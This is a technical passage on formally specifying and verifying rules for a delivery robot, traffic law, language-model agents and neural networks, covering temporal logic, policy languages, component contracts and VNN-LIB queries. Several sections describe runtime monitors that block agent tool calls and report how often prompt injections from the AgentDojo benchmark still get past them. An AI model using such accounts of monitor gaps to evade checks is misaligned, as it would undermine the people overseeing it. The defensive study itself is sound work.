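- ρ(always p) is the lowest value of ρ(p) over the interval
- ρ(eventually p) is the highest value of ρ(p) over the interval

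"If p then q" means "not p, or q". At each moment, the part of the first formula inside the brackets therefore scores max(d − 2, 1.5 − v). A log with three readings gives:

| Distance d (m) | Speed v (m/s) | d − 2 | 1.5 − v | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1.3 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 1 | −0.2 | 1 |
| 1.9 | 1.6 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

"Always" takes the lowest score, so the run fails by 0.1. At the third reading, the robot would have complied if it had been more than 0.1 m further away or at least 0.1 m/s slower.

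A positive score means the run satisfies the formula and a negative one means it doesn't, but a score of 0 can mean either. If a person is exactly 2 m away and the robot drives at 1.6 m/s, the robot is in breach and the score is max(0, −0.1) = 0. If the person is 1.9 m away and the robot drives at 1.5 m/s, the robot complies and the score is also 0. A checker therefore needs the yes-or-no test as well as the score.

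The size of the score is also hard to interpret because it mixes units. The 0.2 in the first row is a speed and the 1 in the second is a distance. If the operator divides each margin by its limit, the third reading scores max(1.9/2 − 1, 1 − 1.6/1.5) = −0.05, so the run still fails, but by a different amount. Because "always" keeps only the worst moment, a run that breaks the rule by 0.1 for an instant scores the same as one that does so for an hour. Other robustness measures exist, and *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026), which turns traffic rules into numerical scores for planning software, notes that the best choice depends on the rule.

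### Road law in temporal logic

Road traffic is the most developed case of legal rules written in temporal logic. Traffic law is often vague. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, gives one reason, which is that courts must be able to judge cases with little evidence. An automated car records the traffic around it, so engineers can hold it to a more precise rule.

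Their paper covers German motorways and draws on the national traffic regulation, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and advice from lawyers. It uses *metric temporal logic* (MTL), which adds time intervals to LTL but keeps its true-or-false propositions. The researchers extract each rule from the legal sources, restate it in precise natural language, define the terms it needs, and then write the formula. Lawyers can check the natural-language version without reading any logic.

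German law requires drivers to keep far enough back to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. In simplified notation, the formula is:

always ((same lane and other vehicle ahead and no cut-in during the last T seconds) → safe distance)

The cut-in condition gives the car T seconds to restore the gap after another vehicle pulls in front of it. The formula is short because the physics is in a separate definition of "safe distance". In the simplest case, both vehicles travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, so the gap only has to cover the distance the follower travels before it starts braking. At 30 m/s, that is 15 m for a system that reacts in 0.5 seconds and 30 m for a driver who reacts in 1 second.

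Other definitions contain legal judgements. For example, a car in a traffic jam may pass vehicles on its left at a "slightly higher speed", and someone has to choose how many km/h counts as "slightly higher".

Maierhofer and colleagues evaluated their rules on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. Such a check can establish whether a vehicle complied during the recording, but not whether it will comply on its next trip. The checking program could also contain errors. Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues reduce that risk in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (2017) by using Isabelle, a program for writing and checking proofs. They state the rules abstractly, give each term a verified concrete definition, and use Isabelle to generate the monitoring code.

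The literature surveyed in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) suggests that nobody has yet formalised a whole traffic code this way. Researchers usually start with a subset. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) covers dual carriageways in LTL. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff) covers junctions and uses MTL because LTL can't express durations. It leaves out pedestrians, cyclists and police officers' signals, and assumes the car has a clear view. These simplifications would exclude most of what the delivery robot has to handle.

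Rules can also conflict, as when a car must cross a solid line to avoid a crash. Engineers handle this with a *rulebook*, a list of rules ordered by priority. *ScenicRules* gives each objective a weight and scores a run by adding the weights of the objectives it violates. In one of its examples, a collision has weight 2³ and insufficient clearance on the right has weight 2⁰, so a run with both scores 9. With powers of two, one violation of weight 8 outweighs violations of weights 4, 2 and 1 together.

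Formalised traffic rules can also constrain a language model. In *SanDRA* (2025), a language model proposes driving actions and a separate program checks them against rules such as the safe-distance rule. The designers wanted explicit checks because a model may misread rules that appear only in its prompt.

### Auditing language models

Sensors can measure a robot's speed, but not whether a chatbot greeted a customer warmly. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) presents a method called TRAC, in which a language model, the *labeller*, marks which propositions are true at each step of the log. A conventional program then applies the LTL formula to those labels.

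The conventional program uses *progression*, rewriting the formula after each step as a requirement on the rest of the run. Suppose the rule is "always (invoice → eventually paid)". If an invoice arrives and nobody pays at that step, the program rewrites the rule as "eventually paid, and always (invoice → eventually paid)". When the payment arrives, the program removes the first part. If the formula ever reduces to "false", the system has broken the rule, and the program can report the steps that led to the violation.

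The researchers tested TRAC on the logs of language-model agents in three simulated settings. One was a delivery task with 27 rules, such as "deliver package 2 before package 1". The others were a cooking game with four rules and a science laboratory with five, including "if you open a door, go through it at the next step".

TRAC was compared with language models acting as judges, which read the log and the rules in English and listed the violations. Some judges also saw examples of compliance and violation, and some received correct labels for every step as well. Each result was an F1 score averaged over 40 runs. F1 combines the share of reported findings that are correct with the share of true findings that the auditor reports.

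TRAC had the highest scores, and even small labelling models combined with it outperformed the largest models acting alone as judges. Correct labels did not reliably help the judges, which suggests that they mainly struggled to reason about order and time.

A second experiment isolated that difficulty with made-up logs of random events. The models had to decide whether event A occurred and event B followed at some later step. The gap between the events ranged from 1 to 1,000 steps. Smaller models began to fail at a gap of about 10 steps and fell to nearly random guessing. The strongest models stayed accurate on this rule but were less accurate on a more complex one that allowed 16 alternative sequences of events.

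These results support using a program for the temporal part, with two reservations. The reference answers in the first experiment came from TRAC's own LTL program with perfect labels, so a rule mistranslated into LTL would lower the judges' scores but never TRAC's. The judges also included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are no longer among the strongest models, so current judges may do better.

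TRAC's own reliability depends on its labels. Alamdari and colleagues prove that its verdicts of "satisfied" and "violated" are sound if the labeller is perfect, but none of their language models was:

| Setting | Accuracy of the labels |
|---|---|
| Delivery task | 77–79% |
| Cooking game | 87–99% |
| Science laboratory | 98–99% |

In the delivery task, the most capable models were hardly more accurate than the smallest. Small error rates also add up over a long log. If errors were independent, a labeller that made one decision per step with 98% accuracy would make at least one mistake in about a third of 20-step runs, since 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33. One wrong label can leave an "always" rule permanently violated, so the researchers also built a version that resets after each verdict and continues monitoring.

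Another version tries to prevent violations. It samples possibilities for the agent's next three steps and intervenes if the estimated risk of a violation is too high. It can choose the best of five new responses, add a reminder of the rule at risk to the prompt, or hand the step to a model instructed only to follow the rules. For every combination of agent and setting, at least one of these interventions reduced violations without a significant loss in task performance. The interventions can't guarantee compliance, because the samples may not include what the agent actually does.

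### Policy languages for agents that call tools

Many company rules for AI agents concern a single action, such as whether an agent may issue a refund. Software can check such a rule just before the action takes effect, and some policy languages also let a solver prove facts about the rules in advance.

AgentSpec, a rule language that Wang, Poskitt and Sun introduced in 2025, works while an agent is running. Cedar is Amazon's open-source language for deciding who may access what. The Common Expression Language (CEL) is Google's language for short conditions, and Google's *Securing the agentic era* (August 2026) announced a checker for it. Amazon's Bedrock service for AI applications has a feature called Automated Reasoning checks, and AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* describes how customers build a policy for these checks from a document.

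| Tool | What a rule can express | Assurance about the policy before use | What it checks only at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | A trigger, such as a tool call, with conditions and a response | No proof as part of the method | Whether the conditions hold, and whether to stop the action or ask a person |
| Cedar | Who may take which action on which resource, and under which conditions | Proof that a policy never grants a given kind of access, or that two policies are equivalent | Each actual request |
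| CEL | Conditions on the data in a request | Proof that an expression is always true, that two expressions are equivalent, or that assertions follow from assumptions | The expression's value for each actual request |
| Automated Reasoning checks | Logical rules drawn from a business document | Test cases | Whether a model's answer, once translated into logic, fits the rules |

Cedar and CEL policies have no memory of earlier requests. Suppose a Cedar policy permits refunds of up to 100 euros. An agent that issues ten refunds of 100 euros complies every time, even if the company meant to limit the total. The application can supply the day's total with each request, and the policy can then limit it. But the proof assumes that total is correct, so the code that adds up the refunds becomes part of the trusted base.

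Google's checker translates CEL expressions into formulas for Z3, the theorem prover that Priya T.V. and Rao used on COMPAS. In one of Google's examples, a policy allows ports 80 and 443 in production, and an AI agent rewrites it as:

`is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443`

CEL applies "and" before "or", so the new version allows port 443 outside production too. The checker reports a violation and gives that case as a counterexample. In another example, an engineer assumes that every port number is either at most 80 or above 1024, and the checker returns port 81 as a counterexample.

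The third kind of check is closest to a compliance contract. The policy's author writes assumptions and assertions, and the checker tries to prove that the assertions hold whenever the assumptions do. Google's example assumes that a request has no approval and doesn't come from an administrator, and asserts that the policy rejects it. The policy fails the check because its first rule admits privileged software into production without checking either condition.

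Google claims that the checker has "zero false positives", meaning that every violation it reports is real. The checker returns "Inconclusive" if a result depends on a custom function it can't model. For compliance, a wrong "Verified" result matters more than a false positive. The checker examines nested data only to a depth that the user sets, and bounded searches in general can miss a counterexample beyond the bound. An auditor should therefore record the depth with the result.

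Amazon's accuracy claims need similar care. *Prove It, Part 2* (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026), written for AWS, advertises "full coverage" at a fraction of the cost of manual checking. AWS also reports "up to 99% verification accuracy" for Automated Reasoning checks, but only where the translation from natural language into logic is unambiguous, which excludes many of the hard cases. AWS customers found repeatedly tuning policies the biggest obstacle, and AWS has added one tool for repairing faulty rules and another for ambiguous terms.

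Several policies may apply to the same action. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes AgentBound, a framework that checks each action against three policies: the agent's access rights, its owner's rules and the rules of the site where it acts. Each check can permit the action, send it for review or deny it, and the strictest result applies. If the access rights permit a refund but the owner's rules require review, the refund has to wait. The software then signs a receipt that identifies the exact version of each policy, so an auditor can repeat the decision later.

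### Choosing a language

A more expressive language lets the specifier state more of a rule, but makes the rule harder to analyse. A kind of question is *decidable* if some program can answer every instance of it in finite time. Cedar's designers kept the language small enough that questions such as "are these two policies equivalent?" are decidable. In LTL, a program can always determine whether two rules contradict each other, but the work can grow exponentially with the length of the formulas. In MTL over continuous time, with exact delays allowed, no program can do this for every pair of rules. Checking a finished log is much easier in all these temporal logics, so an operator who needs only an audit can use a more expressive language than one who needs a proof.

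Formulas are also harder to read. The German rule on leaving a lane free for emergency vehicles takes one sentence to explain to a driver, but Maierhofer and colleagues' formula for it separates wide roads from narrow ones and the leftmost lane from the rest, and requires a different position in each case. A lawyer is unlikely to spot a missing "not" in such a formula, so the natural-language version needs to stay alongside it.

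For the robot as a whole, the operator chooses STL because the policy contains measured limits and a deadline. The network's output f(x) depends only on the current reading x, so "always (x ≤ 2 → f(x) ≤ 1.5)" holds on every possible run exactly when f(x) ≤ 1.5 for every x from 0 to 2. A verifier can check that condition without temporal operators. The duty to stop can't be reduced in the same way, because f(x) doesn't depend on when a breach began.

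## Dividing an obligation among components by contracts

Because real sensors and motor drives have errors, the robot can break the speed rule even if f(x) ≤ 1.5 is proved for every reading from 0 to 2. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.1 m, a person 2 m away may produce a reading of 2.1 m, which the condition does not cover. If the drive can be wrong by 0.05 m/s, a command of 1.5 m/s may produce a speed of 1.55 m/s, which breaks the rule. The operator therefore gives each component its own contract and must show that the contracts together imply the rule.

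### What it means to satisfy a contract

*Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Damm and colleagues, 2018) gives a unified mathematical account of such contracts. The theory starts from *behaviours*, which are possible combinations of values for a system's variables. The robot has four variables: the true distance d to the nearest person, the sensor reading x, the command c and the wheel speed v. A behaviour can describe a whole run, but here it only needs to describe a single moment, because f depends only on the current reading.

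A contract is a pair (A, G) of sets of behaviours. A contains the behaviours that meet the assumption, and G contains those that meet the guarantee. If M is the set of behaviours that a component can produce, the component satisfies the contract when

M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A

where ¬A is the set of behaviours outside A. In words, every behaviour of the component either meets the guarantee or breaks the assumption. Suppose the network's contract assumes x ≤ 2.1 and guarantees c ≤ 1.45. At a reading of 5 m the network commands 2.9 m/s and still satisfies the contract, because the reading breaks the assumption.

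This definition makes some worthless contracts easy to satisfy. If a contract assumes a reading that is both below 1 and above 2, A is empty and every network satisfies the contract. Such a contract is *incompatible*, meaning no environment can meet its assumption. A contract is *inconsistent* if no component can satisfy it, for instance because its guarantee requires a command both below 1 and above 2 for every reading. Both defects are worth checking for before starting a proof.

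### Deriving the speed rule

The robot's three contracts are:

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Nothing blocks its view of the person | x is within 0.1 m of d |
| Network | x ≤ 2.1 | c ≤ 1.45 |
| Motor drive | c changes slowly enough for the motor to follow | v is within 0.05 m/s of c |

The speed rule follows in six lines:

1. Suppose a person is within 2 m, so d ≤ 2.
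2. The sensor's guarantee gives x ≤ d + 0.1.
3. Lines 1 and 2 give x ≤ 2.1, which is the network's assumption.
4. The network's guarantee therefore applies, so c ≤ 1.45.
5. The drive's guarantee gives v ≤ c + 0.05.
6. Lines 4 and 5 give v ≤ 1.5.

Line 3 *discharges* the network's assumption, meaning that another component's guarantee establishes it. Nothing discharges the assumptions of the sensor and the drive, so they become assumptions of the robot's own contract. If someone steps out of a doorway just ahead of a fast robot, the command drops suddenly and the drive's assumption fails. The robot then breaks the speed rule even though every component satisfies its contract.

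The derivation also takes for granted that the network satisfies its contract, which needs a proof about f itself.

There is a general formula for composing two contracts. First enlarge each guarantee to include ¬A, which does not change which components satisfy the contract. Then:

- G = G₁ ∩ G₂
- A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

The second line requires the environment to meet both assumptions, except in behaviours that the guarantees already exclude. For example, a reading of 2.4 m for a person 1.9 m away would break the network's assumption. The sensor's guarantee excludes that reading, so nothing else has to prevent it.

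Composition lets different teams work separately. *Contract-Based Reasoning* (Quinton, Graf and Passerone, 2010) describes the aim as ensuring that the assembled system satisfies its contract if its parts satisfy theirs.

### Replacing a component

A new contract *refines* an old one if any component that satisfies the new contract can replace one that satisfied the old, without anyone else having to redo a proof. With guarantees enlarged as above, (A′, G′) refines (A, G) when A ⊆ A′ and G′ ⊆ G, meaning that the new contract assumes no more than the old one and guarantees no less.

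| Replacement sensor | Refines the old contract? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Error of at most 0.05 m | Yes | All six lines still hold |
| Error of at most 0.3 m | No | Line 3 gives only x ≤ 2.3, which the network's contract does not cover |
| Error of at most 0.05 m, but only in daylight | No | The robot's contract gains an assumption about daylight |

With the 0.3 m sensor, the developer needs a new proof that c ≤ 1.45 for every reading up to 2.3, since the old proof does not cover readings between 2.1 and 2.3. The same network may well pass. If it does, its new contract refines the old one, because it assumes less and guarantees the same. The developer can then supply the network for use with either sensor.

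A component can also have several contracts, perhaps one for speed and one for energy use, and must satisfy them all. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) represent components this way in *Un modèle générique de contrat*, so that engineers can combine requirements of different kinds.

### Contracts along a supply chain

The robot's sensor, network and drive may come from three companies. *Compositional Contract Abstraction for System Design* (Benveniste, Nickovic and Henzinger, 2014) presents contracts as a way to subcontract parts of a design while guaranteeing that they fit together. *The European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), by Heidemann, Herd and colleagues at the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, applies the idea to AI law.

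The method first maps Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act to quality attributes. Article 12, on logs, maps to traceability among others, and Article 14, on human oversight, maps to fairness and explainability among others. The method then sets out "design contracts" for companies in the supply chain, such as the data provider, the AI developer and the system integrator, and each contract leads to technical requirements between those companies. Finally, the method represents each contract in GSN, the diagram notation for assurance cases, with the guarantees as goals that need evidence.

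| System | Party and attribute | An assumption | A guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic-sign recognition for automated parking | Integrator, traceability | The component has logging functions that the integrator can use | The parking system includes those functions |
| Person detection for an inspection robot | Developer, fairness | The training data represent the people in the intended setting | The output is not biased with respect to any protected attribute |
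| Image classifier for a brain-computer interface | Developer, explainability | The training data represent actual use | Heatmaps correctly show which image regions mattered |

Dividing the obligation helps even without a formal proof. The developer's assumption about training data becomes a requirement on the data provider, so it is less likely that both companies will overlook a gap in the data. Similarly, the delivery robot's person-detection contract implies that the sensor's 0.1 m limit must hold for children and wheelchair users, since the operator's definition of "person" includes them.

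These contracts allocate responsibility, but they do not compose as the robot's do. Line 3 of the robot's derivation works because "x ≤ 2.1" means the same thing in both places. The integrator's contract, however, requires "appropriate" logging functions, and a person has to decide whether the developer's functions qualify. The contracts will not support a derivation until the parties replace such words with specifications.

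A private contract also cannot settle who has legal duties under the Act. Heidemann and colleagues explain that a company becomes a provider under Article 25 if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, changes the system's intended purpose or substantially modifies it. The company must then meet a provider's requirements itself, and it can use its suppliers' guarantees only as evidence.

### Contracts for language-model agents

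Contracts for language-model agents vary in how much they specify. In *Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025), a contract lists only the inputs a role requires and the outputs it must produce. For example, a reviewer might require code and have to return a review log. With a DeepSeek model, the system reduced failures on a set of short programming tasks from 112 to 34. With a small OpenAI model on larger tasks, failures fell only from 103 to 90. The system also introduced structured messages and a staged workflow, so these results don't show the effect of the contracts alone. Another language model classified the failures, which adds some uncertainty to the counts.

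The contracts in *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) describe a class of acceptable outcomes, which can include declining to answer or passing the case to a person. They also set limits on the agent, and a company can keep these limits in a separate file if several contracts share them. Ye and Tan concentrate on limits and add conservation laws for delegation. For example, an agent with a budget of 100,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) cannot give two helpers 60,000 each.

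### Guarantees that hold with some probability

A language model's answers vary between runs, so some contracts guarantee compliance only with a stated probability. Gössler, Xu and Girault (2012) applied this idea to components in *Probabilistic Contracts for Component-based Design*, before language-model agents existed.

Bhardwaj divides an agent's rules into hard ones, which it must never break, and soft ones, which it may break briefly if it recovers. "Reveal no personal data" might be hard and "keep a professional tone" soft. A contract also lists preconditions and recovery actions. An agent *(p, δ, k)-satisfies* the contract over a session if, given the preconditions:

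- with probability at least p, it obeys every hard rule at every step; and
- with probability at least p, whenever the share of soft rules it obeys falls below 1 − δ, the share returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

With 20 soft rules, δ = 0.1 and k = 3, the agent may break two of the rules at any time. If it breaks three, it has three steps to get back to two or fewer.

Recovery makes long sessions more manageable. If an agent complies at each step with probability 0.99, independently, the chance of 100 compliant steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If recovery repairs 95% of violations, the chance that no violation goes unrepaired is at least 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 95%. Bhardwaj presents this as a change from unreliable to deployable, but the 95% figure includes sessions in which violations occurred and were repaired. For hard rules, the relevant figure is 37%, because a violation counts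 even if it is later repaired.

A hard guarantee with p = 0.95 allows one session in twenty to break a hard rule, and no one can tell in advance which one. The probability also depends on the mix of sessions, so an attacker who keeps sending the requests that cause violations can raise the violation rate far above 5%.

Bhardwaj also tracks *drift*, a score D from 0 to 1 that combines the share of rules broken with the difference between the agent's recent mix of actions and a compliant reference. The paper models drift as

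dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW

where α is the rate at which drift builds up, γ is the strength of the correction and σ dW is random noise. In the long run, average drift settles at α/γ. With α = 0.02 and γ = 0.1, for example, it settles at 0.2. The theorem notes that the average stays below 1 if γ is greater than α, but D cannot exceed 1 by definition, so only the value of α/γ is informative. It is also a theorem about the equation, and an agent need not follow the equation.

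Bhardwaj tested the method on seven models in 1,980 sessions. Measured drift stayed below 0.27, and compliance with hard rules ranged from 88% to 100%. The monitored agents detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that the unmonitored agents missed. Adding a monitor should increase detection, and this increase does not show that the monitored agents broke fewer rules.

### Composing probabilities

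For an agent A that passes its work to an agent B, Bhardwaj gives four conditions under which their contracts compose:

- A's output has the type that B expects.
- A's output, together with the conditions on the handoff, meets B's preconditions.
- B's policies forbid nothing that A's policies allow.
- B's preconditions still hold after A recovers from a violation.

The condition on policies excludes many sensible designs. For example, it fails when A may issue refunds and B may only write emails, even though separating those duties is good practice. Such a pair may still be safe, but the theorem does not cover it.

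If failures are also independent, the probabilities multiply. If five agents each satisfy their contracts with probability 0.95, and the four handoffs between them each succeed with probability 0.98, the pipeline succeeds with probability 0.95⁵ × 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.71. A pipeline of fairly reliable agents can thus fail in more than a quarter of sessions.

It is doubtful that agents fail independently when they use the same model. Suppose two agents each fail 10% of the time. A chain of the two works only if both succeed, whereas a redundant pair, such as two reviewers checking the same document, fails only if both fail.

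| How the failures are related | Chain succeeds | Redundant pair fails |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 81% | 1% |
| Always together | 90% | 10% |
| Never together | 80% | 0% |

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured how often two agents failed on the same tasks, using 18,000 two-agent tasks scored by a fixed program. When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks on which at least one did. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the association between their failures. Choosing that model from a different vendor did not reduce it significantly further.

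The first paper warned that multiplying probabilities becomes too optimistic for a chain of agents that share a model. The follow-up proves that the product instead understates the chain's reliability for two agents whose failures tend to coincide. The calculation is too optimistic for redundant agents, because it overstates the benefit of adding a second agent that tends to fail in the same cases. In one illustration, three agents of the same model, each 61% reliable, decide by majority. They would fail 34% of the time if their failures were independent, and about 37% of the time with a correlation like the measured one.

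An engineer can drop the independence assumption and add up the failure rates instead, but the success rate this guarantees is often too low to be useful. Four agents that each fail 25% of the time might all fail on different tasks, in which case the chain would fail every time, so its guaranteed success rate is 0. The simplest remedy is to run the whole chain many times and count the successes. If that isn't possible, an engineer can use the method of Bhardwaj and colleagues, which measures how often pairs and trios of agents succeed on the same tasks and calculates the lowest overall success rate consistent with those measurements. On one four-agent chain, pairs alone gave a minimum of 25%, and adding trios raised it to 41%. The result applies only to the tested mix of tasks, model versions and arrangement of agents.

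### Supervising agents over time

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) return to yes-or-no guarantees in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*. Their system, ContrAgent, checks the sequence of an agent's tool calls against contracts written in a version of LTL for finite runs. The contracts separate what the agent decides, such as which tool to call, from what its environment determines, such as user input and permissions, and their assumptions may mention only the environment.

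In one ContrAgent example, the agent may issue a refund only after an approval, and only up to $42. If the agent has approval but proposes a refund of $50, ContrAgent blocks the call before it takes effect and returns an explanation. A rule such as "send a confirmation after every refund" stays pending until the agent complies. ContrAgent sends a reminder at the end of the session, and a rule still pending after that counts as violated. "Eventually" rules therefore get a definite verdict, which they lack in ordinary LTL.

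Xiao and colleagues distinguish an assumption from a trigger inside a guarantee. If the contract for the robot's network assumed "always x ≤ 2.1" over a whole trip, a single reading of 5 m would break the assumption and cancel the guarantee for the rest of the trip. For whole trips, the condition therefore has to be a trigger inside the guarantee: always (x ≤ 2.1 → c ≤ 1.45).

They tested live enforcement on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven areas, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. "Success" is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and "safety" is the share of forbidden tasks that it did not carry out.

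| Method | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% | – |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

With a weaker Gemini model, prompting's safety fell to 45% while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%, because ContrAgent's checks do not depend on the agent's model. The contracts did less well on recorded runs from 23 models, catching about 75% of the unsafe runs. Xiao and colleagues attribute the gap to rules the contracts did not cover.

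Coverage also limits protection against malicious instructions hidden in emails or search results. On recorded attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark, ContrAgent reduced the attacks' success rate from 18% to 5.3%. Most of the remaining attacks involved no malicious tool call, so the monitor had nothing to block. The contracts also drew on the benchmark's record of each task's legitimate recipients, which a company might not have. A version built from the attack recordings lowered the rate to 1.7%, but the researchers tested it on those same attacks.

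A further experiment shows how much a score can depend on one rule. On the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, Claude 3.7 reached the right outcome in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the area. When the researchers also required it to break no rule, the figure was 0% in every area. Nearly all its successful runs broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. When the researchers left that rule out, the figures were 59%, 26% and 19%. An auditor who saw only the 0% might conclude that the agent was ignoring its procedures altogether.

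ContrAgent's verdicts are deterministic, but the agent's behaviour may still be unpredictable. A blocked agent may give up on a task it could have completed properly, as happened in SOPBench's healthcare tasks. Xiao and colleagues leave composing contracts across several agents to future work.

### Circular reasoning

Composition can go wrong when two components each assume what the other guarantees. Suppose a seller guarantees to deliver if the buyer pays, and the buyer guarantees to pay if the seller delivers. Both satisfy their contracts if neither does anything, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the goods will arrive. The composition formula avoids this mistake by giving the combined contract the assumption "the buyer pays or the seller delivers". No outside party can make that assumption true, so the circular dependency remains unresolved.

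The same thing can happen inside the robot. Suppose a cheaper sensor is accurate to 0.1 m only while the robot drives at 1.5 m/s or less. The sensor's accuracy then depends on the speed, and the speed limit depends on the sensor's accuracy. If a person walks beside the robot, 2 m away, for a whole trip but the sensor reads 5 m, the network commands 2.9 m/s. At that speed, the sensor's contract guarantees nothing about the reading. No component has broken its contract, but the robot is driving at nearly twice the limit.

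A time delay can make the argument valid. Suppose the sensor's contract guarantees an accurate reading whenever the speed was at most 1.5 m/s at the *previous* step. If the drive's assumption holds throughout, the proof goes step by step:

1. The robot starts at rest, so the first reading is accurate.
2. An accurate reading keeps the speed at or below 1.5 m/s during that step.
3. That speed makes the next reading accurate, and line 2 applies again.

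This is a proof by induction, so it needs a starting point that does not rely on the circle, here a robot at rest. It also needs a delay somewhere in the circle, so that no guarantee depends on itself at the same moment. Each guarantee must also be one that can only be broken at a definite step, such as a speed limit. A promise to act eventually has no such step. If a buyer and seller each promise to act eventually provided the other eventually does, both can wait forever. Making one promise unconditional fixes this, for instance by having the buyer pay first.

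Agents that revise each other's work also form loops. Bhardwaj and colleagues allow no loops in their networks of agents, so a writer and a reviewer that pass a draft back and forth fit their method only if the engineer treats each pass as a separate step.

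## Stating a property of a neural network

The contract for the robot's network assumes a reading of at most 2.1 m and guarantees a command of at most 1.45 m/s. To prove it, a verifier needs the contract as an exact question about f. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, describe the form that most verifiers accept. With A for the assumption about the inputs and G for the guarantee about the outputs, it is:

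for every x, A(x) → G(f(x))

The verifier searches for a counterexample, which is an x that makes A(x) true and G(f(x)) false. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

Verifiers use different search algorithms, but nearly all take the same two kinds of file. One contains the network, usually in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a format that stores a network's weights and the operations that use them. The other contains the query, usually written in VNN-LIB. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists both as the standard formats of the field's annual contest.

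### The robot's query

In VNN-LIB 2.0, the query for the robot's network is:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 2.1))
(assert (> Y[0] 1.45))
```

A complete file also starts with a line giving the language version. The first three lines above declare a network with one input number, X[0], and one output number, Y[0]. Operators come before the values they compare, so `(<= X[0] 2.1)` means X[0] ≤ 2.1. The lower bound of 0 comes from the sensor, which sets negative readings to 0. The last line states the opposite of the guarantee, because the query describes a counterexample.

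The verifier looks for a value of X[0] that makes all three assertions true. Any solution is a reading at which the network breaks its contract. If there is no solution, the contract holds for every reading from 0 to 2.1.

An engineer can also get "no solution" by mistake. If she swaps the two input bounds, no reading can meet both, so every network passes, as with an incompatible contract. She can check for this by deleting the last assertion and running the query again. The query then describes only the permitted inputs, so it should have a solution.

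### What VNN-LIB 2.0 repairs

Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version in December 2025. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, explain its theory and name four faults in version 1.0:

| Fault in version 1.0 | Consequence | Answer in version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No formal syntax | Different verifiers accepted incompatible variants of the language | A formal grammar |
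| Too little expressiveness | A query could cover only one network, with one input array and one output array | Several networks, several input and output arrays, and access to hidden layers |
| No types | A query could not state whether the verifier should treat numbers as exact or rounded | A numeric type for every input and output |
| No semantics | Nobody could prove that a tool interpreted queries correctly | A mathematical definition of every query |

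Engineers worked around the second fault by merging the two networks they wanted to compare into one ONNX file. The verifier then analysed a file that nobody would deploy, and it couldn't reuse its results for one copy of a network when it analysed another copy.

Computers usually run networks with numbers rounded to a format such as the 32-bit `float32`, but many verifiers treat arithmetic as exact. Engineers used to leave open which kind of arithmetic a property referred to, but the types now specify it. An engineer who writes `real`, as in the robot's query, explicitly permits exact reasoning and accepts that the result may not hold for the network as it runs.

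Roy and colleagues also wrote the whole definition in Agda, a *proof assistant* like Isabelle. Agda's checks rule out contradictions between parts of the standard, which a reader could miss in the prose version.

### What ONNX leaves undefined

A VNN-LIB query is incomplete on its own because the network is in a separate ONNX file. The assertion Y[0] > 1.45 has an exact meaning only if something defines which function that file represents, and nothing does, because ONNX has no formal semantics. Cordeiro and colleagues found that the ONNX documentation described convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in one sentence with no proper mathematical definition. It also referred readers to other software for details of several operations.

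Roy and colleagues work around the problem with a *network theory*, a list of what any model format must supply before VNN-LIB can use it. The list includes:

- the numeric types and the values each one contains;
- the meaning of arithmetic and comparisons on those values;
- a way to refer to the output of any step inside a model; and
- a rule that assigns to each model and output the function that the model computes.

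VNN-LIB 2.0 takes these items as given, much as a contract does with its assumption. If a new version of ONNX adds a number format, someone has to update the network theory but not the query language.

This makes the query language rigorous, but it doesn't fill the gap in ONNX. If a verifier and a robot's software treat the edges of a camera image differently, they can compute different functions from the same file, and a proof about one function does not cover the other. The delivery robot's network only multiplies, adds and applies r, so the two programs are unlikely to interpret it differently. For a larger network, the interpretation of the ONNX file belongs in the trusted base.

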